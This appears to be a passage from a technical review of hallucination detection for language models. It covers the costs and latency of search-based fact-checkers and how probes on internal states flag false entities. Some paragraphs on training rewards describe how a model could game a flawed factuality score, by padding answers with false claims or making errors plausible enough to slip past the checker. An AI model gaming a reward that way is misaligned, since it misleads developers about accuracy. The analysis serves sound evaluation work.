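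When Xie and colleagues forced FIRE to search at least once for every claim, the share of false claims it caught rose from 74% to 78%, but the share of true claims it wrongly rejected rose from 16% to 19%. On their 631 claims, that is about 6 more errors caught and 14 more false alarms, for nearly twice the search cost. So far, skipping these searches has done little harm to overall accuracy, partly because the searches weren't very informative. With better retrieval, skipping them would reduce accuracy more.

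A model's stated confidence is also an unreliable basis for deciding when to search. When Xie and colleagues stopped GPT-4o mini from writing out its reasoning, its search cost for 559 claims rose from $0.20 to $0.59. The claims were the same, so the prompt itself must affect how often the model searches.

EAVer learned its confidence labels from Claude Opus 4.8, which marked a claim "high" if it could recall the fact specifically. A model with 8 billion parameters can recall far fewer facts, so copying these labels may teach it to mark claims "high" even when it can't recall the facts behind them.

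### What the cheaper checks cost, and how long they take

These methods greatly weaken the argument that search-based checking of finished answers costs too much. If search costs $0.75 per 1,000 queries and running an 8-billion-parameter model costs about as much as running GPT-6 Luna, a check costs about 1.1 cents with VeriFastScore, nearly all of it for search, and roughly half a cent with EAVer. The cheapest VeriScore setup costs 5 cents at 2026 prices. For a service with a million answers a day, EAVer would cut the annual cost from about $19 million to about $2 million.

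At half a cent, checking an answer costs slightly less than writing a 300-token answer with Claude Opus 5.5, so a paid service could plausibly check every answer. But that is more than 25 times the cost of an answer from GPT-6 Luna, which a free service might use.

A cheaper check isn't necessarily faster. EAVer handles its groups one after another, and the model has to wait for each search to finish before it can continue. If the model writes most of the 2,474 tokens in a check, generating them takes up to 29 seconds at 85 tokens per second, and the searches add about four seconds. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' parallel version of VeriScore takes under five seconds.

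VeriFastScore is better suited to starting the search early because its queries are the sentences of the answer. A system could send each sentence as soon as the writer finished it, and most of the evidence would have arrived by the end of the answer. The checker would then need about 9.5 seconds to write its list of claims and verdicts, compared with about 4 seconds to write the answer.

The checker itself also still needs substantial computing. VeriFastScore takes 9.5 seconds of model time per answer, so checking a million answers a day would keep about 110 copies of its model running continuously, compared with about 960 for VeriScore.

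None of this allows strictly live checking, because VeriFastScore and EAVer both process the complete answer before giving a verdict. Even a sentence-by-sentence checker would lag behind the model generating the text by at least the time one search takes, or about 75 tokens.

### Using the check as a training reward

Developers can also use a fast checker to train models to make fewer false claims. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a batch of answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest setup, the next batch can't start until every answer has been scored, so a slow checker leaves expensive hardware idle.

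Suppose a training run scores 100,000 answers, 100 at a time. At 104 seconds per answer, VeriScore would add 29 hours to the run. VeriFastScore would add 6.4 hours, and a checker that takes 5 seconds per answer would add 1.4 hours. Search fees are a smaller concern, at about $1,700 for VeriScore, $1,050 for VeriFastScore and $240 for EAVer.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sped up VeriScore so that it could be used as a training reward. It is less clear whether VeriFastScore is fast enough for this. Rajendhran and colleagues name training rewards as a motivation, but list among its limitations that the checker is still too slow to suit reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat models. NGRAM at UMD and Lambda Labs, the two groups behind the model, nevertheless suggest this use on its download page. A developer who can tolerate a wait of 23 seconds per batch could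 use it this way.

The researchers also tried to remove most of the remaining delay with a version that outputs only a score, without listing claims. Its accuracy was 75% on the answers it had trained on but 45% on new ones, and they abandoned it.

Speed isn't the only requirement for a reward. If the reward were simply the share of claims that the evidence supports, a model could earn full marks by making one safe claim and stopping. VeriFastScore therefore combines that share, P, with a measure of quantity, R, which is the number of claims divided by a target number and capped at 1:

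score = 2PR / (P + R)

With a target of 20, an answer that makes ten claims, all supported, has P = 1 and R = 0.5, so it scores 0.67. If the model adds ten more claims, five of them false, P falls to 0.75 but R rises to 1, so the score rises to 0.86. A model trained on this score would learn to add five false claims to an answer that had none. Rajendhran and colleagues designed the score for comparing models, and a developer who wanted to train on it would have to penalise false claims more heavily.

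Training also reinforces any falsehood that the checker accepts. EAVer and VeriFastScore each accept more than a third of unsupported claims, so a model can raise its score by making its errors more plausible instead of less frequent. A confidence test adds to this risk, because a false claim that sounds like common knowledge may never reach the search step. A higher reward therefore wouldn't show that the answers had become more accurate, and developers would need a different checker, or people, to find out.

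## Classifiers that read internal states: training on short and on long answers

A search-based checker takes about five seconds to check a claim, long enough for a model to write a whole answer. A probe avoids this delay by using internal states that the model already computes to estimate whether each new token belongs to a false statement. This makes probes the main candidates for live checking, but their performance depends heavily on the text used to train them.

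### How a linear probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer the token has a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. A *linear probe* takes the hidden state hᵢ of token i at one chosen layer and computes

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

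The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until tokens from false statements tend to score high and the rest low.

Obeso and colleagues read the hidden state about 95% of the way through the model's layers, which is layer 30 in Llama-3.1-8B. Their linear probe does 4,096 multiplications per token, about one two-millionth of the roughly eight billion the model does. It needs no search, extra samples or second model, and its score is available almost as soon as the model generates the token.

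Research by Ferrando and others, which Obeso and colleagues cite, provides some evidence of why this works. They found directions in a model's activations that correspond to whether it knows an entity. These directions also influence whether the model answers a question or declines. A linear probe can detect such a direction even if the model's text sounds equally confident whether or not it knows the entity.

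### Labelling entities and training on them

A probe that scores tokens needs training labels attached to exact places in the text. Pipelines like SAFE reword the claims they extract, so the claims no longer match exact places in the original. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) instead labels individual entities, marking which ones were hallucinated in 157 biographies by GPT-3.5. The paper uses this dataset to test uncertainty scores with 17 models. Scores based on individual token probabilities flagged too many entities as hallucinated. Scores that used context did better but were still inadequate.

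A set of 157 biographies is small for training a classifier. Obeso and colleagues therefore automated the labelling with Claude Sonnet 4 and web search, and wrote about ten times as many prompts as the 2,280 in LongFact. The new prompts cover specialised topics, famous people, research questions to be answered with references, and landmark American court cases. In each prompt, they also requested as many names, numbers and dates as possible, so the answers contain more entities than usual. They avoided less famous court cases because the models often refused to discuss them. This could be a weakness for legal work, where many of the cases lawyers need to check are obscure.

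Labelled spans are often longer than the actual error. If a biography says "born in 2002" and only the year is wrong, the tokens for "born in" still carry the label "hallucinated". Obeso and colleagues handle this with a loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) that has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in span s)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln p for an item labelled hallucinated and −ln(1 − p) for any other. The first sum covers all tokens, with a weight aᵢ of 10 for tokens inside a labelled span and 1 for the rest, because most tokens lie outside any entity and would otherwise dominate the sum. The second sum includes only the highest-scoring token in each span.

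Suppose the three tokens of a hallucinated span score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Leaving out the weights, the first sum is 4.7 for this span, mostly because of the two low scores. The second sum is only 0.1, because it needs just one high score to be small. For a correct entity, the second sum is small only if every token scores low. Training starts with ω at 0, when every token provides a signal, and gradually raises it to 1 so that the probe can focus on the token that reveals the error. At test time, an entity's score is also that of its highest-scoring token.

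The weights also limit the effect of hallucinations that Claude missed. These count as background text, so the probe receives only a small penalty for flagging them.

### Training on short answers and testing on long ones

Trivia answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, so developers could save a lot of money if a probe trained on trivia also worked on long answers. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained some probes only on TriviaQA answers and others on long answers, varied the amount of training data, and averaged three runs for each amount.

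On long answers, the TriviaQA-trained probes scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than the probes trained on long answers. Training on more short answers improved them but did not close the gap at any training-set size tested. Probes trained only on long answers transferred much better, scoring within 0.05 AUROC of the TriviaQA-trained probes on TriviaQA.

A gap of 0.10 is large here. The linear probe for this model scores 0.85 on LongFact when trained on mixed data. A score 0.10 lower would be 0.75, about the same as perplexity, which needs no training. A probe trained only on trivia may therefore add little to the token probabilities that the model provides.

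Answer length may not fully explain the gap. The experiment measures training set size in examples, and a long answer has dozens of labelled entities while a TriviaQA answer has one, so the probes trained on long answers also had far more labels. The TriviaQA set left out borderline questions, so the probes trained on it had no borderline cases to learn from. The same Claude pipeline labelled the long training and test answers, so a probe trained on long answers could gain by learning that pipeline's labelling patterns.

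The TriviaQA result is some reassurance that the probe did not mostly learn to imitate Claude. TriviaQA's labels come from reference answers, and a probe that had mostly learned to imitate Claude would not have come so close to one trained on TriviaQA. Whatever caused the gap, the training data for a detector meant for long answers should include long answers.

A further problem with some designs for short answers is that they read the hidden state at one fixed position, such as the last token of the answer, as many earlier probes do. The last token is next to the fact in question in a six-token answer, but may be hundreds of tokens away in a long one. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compares such probes with a classifier that looks at every token. The classifier computes features for each token, keeps each feature's highest value across the answer, and scores the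 answer from those values. Its advantage over fixed-position probes was larger on LongFact, with answers of up to 256 or 1,024 tokens, than on question-answering sets with average answer lengths of 6 to 35 tokens.

Fujikawa and Sato also explain why averaging over all the tokens works less well. If only s of an answer's T tokens carry a sign of the error, averaging shrinks the signal available for training by a factor of about T/s, which is 100 for 3 such tokens in 300. For much the same reason, a few doubtful tokens barely change the perplexity of a long answer.

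These LongFact results call for some caution, because GPT-5 mini labelled the answers from memory, and judges without search accept many false claims. The classifier also gives one score to the whole answer, so it can't show where an error is. It is fast, though, and handles several thousand short answers per second.

### Probes that fail on other kinds of text

A probe can score well by learning something that merely correlates with hallucination in its training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a case of this in RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. The dataset mixes question answering, summarisation and "data-to-text" (writing prose from structured records). For Llama-2-7B, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the data-to-text answers, compared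 with 52% of the question-answering ones and 46% of the summaries.

A deliberately naive classifier that labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer correct reached an AUROC of 0.71, although it does not use the answer's content. Published detectors that use internal states scored between 0.70 and 0.75 on the same data. Such a detector can easily identify the task because the structured records have a distinctive format. A linear probe trained to recognise that format from the activations made no mistakes.

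Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. The AUROC of a linear classifier fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and the more elaborate detectors did about as badly. They also describe earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann on a probe meant to recognise true statements. Negating the statements reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2024), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues had already found that probes were reliable on text like their training data but generalised poorly from one document-based task to another. The probes also did badly when trained on errors that people had edited into texts and tested on errors that a model had made on its own.

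These problems apply only partly to the probes of Obeso and colleagues, which did much better on new material. The probes scored as well on medical answers from HealthBench, which they weren't trained on, as on LongFact. Obeso and colleagues also tested them on MATH, where an error is a wrong final answer instead of an invented entity. The linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. For the 8B model, the two were about equal.

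One likely reason for the difference is that moving from LongFact to HealthBench changes little besides the subject. Both contain long answers written from memory, and the same pipeline labelled them. Dubanowska and colleagues changed both the dataset and the kind of error, and used whole-answer labels. They also mainly studied whether answers stick to a document, and the causes of those errors can differ from the causes of memory errors. The MATH results are better evidence that the probes learned something general, since the MATH labels don't depend on Claude's fact-checking. A developer would still be wise to test a probe on each new kind of text before relying on it.

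### Results on long answers

For their best probes, Obeso and colleagues also train the model with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers and leaves its original weights unchanged. Training these matrices together with the probe makes the hidden states show more clearly whether an entity is false.

The table gives AUROC, with recall at a 10% false positive rate in brackets. The researchers trained these probes on about 25,000 labelled answers, some of them short, from five models.

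| Probe | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 (59%) | 0.86 (58%) | 0.92 (76%) |
| LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 (68%) | 0.90 (68%) | 0.97 (91%) |
| Linear, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.87 (65%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.95 (86%) |
| LoRA, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.90 (72%) | 0.91 (71%) | 0.98 (95%) |

For comparison, the best uncertainty score on the 70B model's LongFact answers had an AUROC of 0.71 and caught 39% of the hallucinated entities. The simplest probe catches well over 1.5 times as many, with almost no computation. It performed similarly on names, dates, places and other kinds of entity. Probes still do worse on long answers than on short ones, although the difference looks larger than it is because the TriviaQA set is easy.

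The adapters sit inside the model that writes the answer, so as a side effect they change what it writes. Obeso and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare answers from the adapted and original versions of the 8B model. They also tested both versions on MMLU, which covers general knowledge and reasoning.

| Version | AUROC on LongFact | GPT-4.1 preferred it to the original | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0.854 | 50% | 70.9% |
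| LoRA, as in the results above | 0.894 | 34% | 67.4% |
| LoRA with a strong KL penalty | 0.890 | 53% | 71.2% |

The version behind the headline results makes the model noticeably worse. The last row adds a penalty based on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × KL divergence

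With λ at 0.5, the model writes about as well as before and the detector's AUROC falls by only 0.004, so developers can mostly avoid the side effect. Obeso and colleagues recommend this setting.

Some of the changes in behaviour were welcome. When the probe was attached to the last layer and the adapters were only lightly constrained, the 70B model still named the wrong referee for a match but added that it could not confirm the name. The researchers present this and a few similar cases as anecdotes.

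Some probes designed for long answers score claims instead of entities. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this using the hidden states from a single answer, with up to 100 times less computation than resampling. That reduction is plausible, since IUQ processes about 190 tokens for every token it checks.

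Unlike entity probes, claim scoring covers statements that contain no suspicious name or date. But it requires extracting the claims first, so it suits finished answers, where it could replace resampling with a fraction of the computation. Entity probes can run while the model is still writing.

### What a reader would see

Suppose an answer names 40 entities and 4 of them are false. With the LoRA probe for the 70B model, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, the expected results are

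correct flags = 4 × 0.72 ≈ 2.9

false alarms = 36 × 0.10 = 3.6

In an answer with 40 entities, four of them false, the probe flags six or seven, and fewer than half of those flags are right. It usually misses one of the four errors. If it catches each error independently, it finds all four in only 27% of such answers. If only one of the 40 entities were false, about one flag in six would be right.

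Even these estimates may be too favourable. In the tests, the researchers took each entity's boundaries from the labels and scored only the text inside them. In live use, nobody marks the entities in advance, so a high score on an ordinary word between two entities would be another false alarm, which the published AUROC doesn't count.

The probe looks better when compared with search-based checkers. EAVer, the most economical of them, catches about 64% of unsupported claims in FaStFact-Bench and wrongly flags about 12% of supported ones. The LoRA probe does slightly better without searching, catching 72% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagging 10% of supported ones. The comparison is rough, because EAVer was tested against human labels and the probe against labels like those it had trained on. Still, it suggests that probes and search-based checkers make errors at broadly similar rates,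 and that nearly all the detectors share the probe's weakness.

A system could also use the probe to decide what to look up. In the example, it would search for six or seven entities instead of 40. Those searches would cost about half a cent at $0.75 per 1,000, plus the calls to read the results. Search could clear many of the false alarms, but the errors that the probe missed, about a quarter of the total, would still reach the reader.

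### Stopping the answer when the score is high

In their *selective answering* experiment, Obeso and colleagues tried a simpler response to a high score, which was to have the system abstain as soon as any token scored above 0.5. They used SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, and the version of the probe with a strong KL penalty.

With monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Out of 1,000 questions, the original model gives 212 correct answers and 549 wrong ones, while the monitored model gives 96 correct and 95 wrong. Monitoring avoids 83% of the wrong answers but loses 55% of the correct ones.

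The trade-off was worse for some of the smaller models. A probe can't make a model reliable on questions it can rarely answer correctly. Qwen-2.5-7B's correct answers fell from 44 to 13 per 1,000 questions, while its accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 5.5% to 11.3%.

SimpleQA answers are short, and the same rule would fail on long ones. If an answer contains 40 true entities and the threshold wrongly flags each with a probability of 10%, the chance of no false alarm is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, so the system would abandon nearly every correct answer. To abandon fewer than 10% of them, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 3 true entities in 1,000, and a threshold that strict would miss many more of the false ones. These figures assume that errors are independent, but they would have to be extremely clustered for the rule to work.

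A long answer therefore needs a local response, such as marking the entity, looking it up or rewriting the sentence. A probe's speed is an advantage here. The labelled entities had a median length of five tokens. At 85 tokens per second, holding back five tokens delays the text by about 0.06 seconds and lets a system act on most flags before the reader sees the entity and before the model writes a paragraph that depends on it. Obeso and colleagues did not test any of these responses on long answers.

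### False relations, closed models and the cost of labels

Entity probes are weakest where every entity is real but the relation between them is false. Their training labels cover some of these errors, because Obeso and colleagues told Claude to count an entity as correct only if it was right in its sentence. A real prize with the wrong year would count as incorrect. Claude also sometimes labelled a whole phrase when it couldn't pin the error on one name, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". But 90% of the spans were no longer than 13 tokens, so the probes had few examples of this kind to learn from. They would probably miss an error in an answer that wrongly presents one true fact as the cause of another.

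The model's knowledge also limits these classifiers. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) cites a finding by Cheang and colleagues that internal states no longer separate true from false statements when the model has partial knowledge of the subject. Statements made with partial knowledge may be common in long answers about moderately well-known people and events.

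Probes also need access to the model's activations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could run them on their own models, but a customer who gets only text back, such as a law firm, has to rely on the provider's probe or have a second model check the text.

Training a probe still requires web search, but at an earlier stage. The 25,000 training answers included about 22,000 long ones, and Claude had to check each of these online. At the VeriScore prices given earlier, 5 cents to $1.42 per answer, labelling the long answers would cost between about $1,100 and $31,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, since many of these answers were longer than the ones behind those prices.

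That is a small sum for a large service. EAVer costs roughly half a cent per answer, much less than VeriScore, but checking a million answers a day with it would still cost about $5,000 a day. A week of these checks would cost more than the higher labelling figure. Developers can also train probes on less data. For three further models, Obeso and colleagues used only 2,000 long answers each, and the LoRA probes still scored between 0.87 and 0.89 on LongFact.

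A new model needs its own probe because its hidden states differ, but that probe can be trained on text and labels from an earlier model. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own. Obeso and colleagues released their data, and *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) used it to train linear and multi-layer probes on Qwen2.5-7B. Reusing labels also passes any systematic errors in them to the new probes.

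Because such a detector takes so little compute, it is also attractive as a training reward. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to find a model's hallucinations and then to reward it for retracting or correcting them. It presents this as an alternative to language-model judges, which can be slow. As with search-based rewards, the model may learn to make errors that the detector misses.

### Probes on a second model

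A probe can run on a different model from the one that generated the answer. When Obeso and colleagues ran their probes on answers by other models, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than for a probe on the generating model. Most of the signal must therefore be available to any capable model that reads the text, and the generating model's uncertainty adds only a little. Using a different model removes the need for access to the generating model's weights, but this second model has to read every answer.

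Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, designed a detector around this idea. A separate *observer* model reads the source document, the question and the finished answer in a single pass, without generating text. The detector takes the observer's hidden states from a layer near the middle, averages them over the answer, and applies a linear classifier. On RAGTruth, it reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 with observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each check took 60 to 198 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100.

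Reading the hidden states worked far better than prompting the observer model to judge the answer. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same four models whether any part of the answer was unsupported, the AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. They used a single untuned prompt, so better prompts would probably narrow the gap. But Obeso and colleagues tried many prompts on long answers and still found a similar gap, which makes a large gap more credible.

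However, this experiment tests only whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document. The observer is given that document, which probably explains why a model with 3 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 14 billion. Detecting errors about the world depends on facts stored in the observer itself, and Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models did better.

RAGTruth's mixture of tasks also inflates the scores here, as Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge. Calculating AUROC for each task and then averaging lowers the best probe's score from 0.89 to 0.86. On a second dataset, HaluEval, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, even though RAGTruth includes summaries.

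The probe was also much less useful on accurate models. About 10% of the answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 contained hallucinations, compared with 38% to 56% for the four open models. On the two GPT models, the best probe's F1 was about 0.40 at the default threshold, compared with 0.76 overall. Newer models make even fewer errors, so an operator would have to choose a new threshold and accept that many flags will be wrong.

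In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. They had SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) read answers by Mistral-7B. Their best classifier scored 0.242 on the area under the precision-recall curve when it used SmolLM2's hidden states and 0.221 when it used Mistral's own. Guessing would score 0.005. The test contained only 57 tokens at which a hallucination began, so the difference is too small to show that observers are better, and the simplest classifiers scored higher on Mistral's states. Gupta and Buscaldi also say that their method needs too much memory to run live and that they haven't tested it on long-form text.

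Itkin's detector doesn't use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer either. It computes 33 features for each word, such as whether the word appears in the source document and how unlikely it is according to a small language model. A second network then processes the features in sequence, which helps because hallucinated words come in runs. In RAGTruth, a word that follows a hallucinated one is hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a word that follows a correct one. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.84 for individual words and lost less than 4% on answers by models that were not in its training data. Many of its features compare the answer with the source, so those features would be useless for an answer written from memory.
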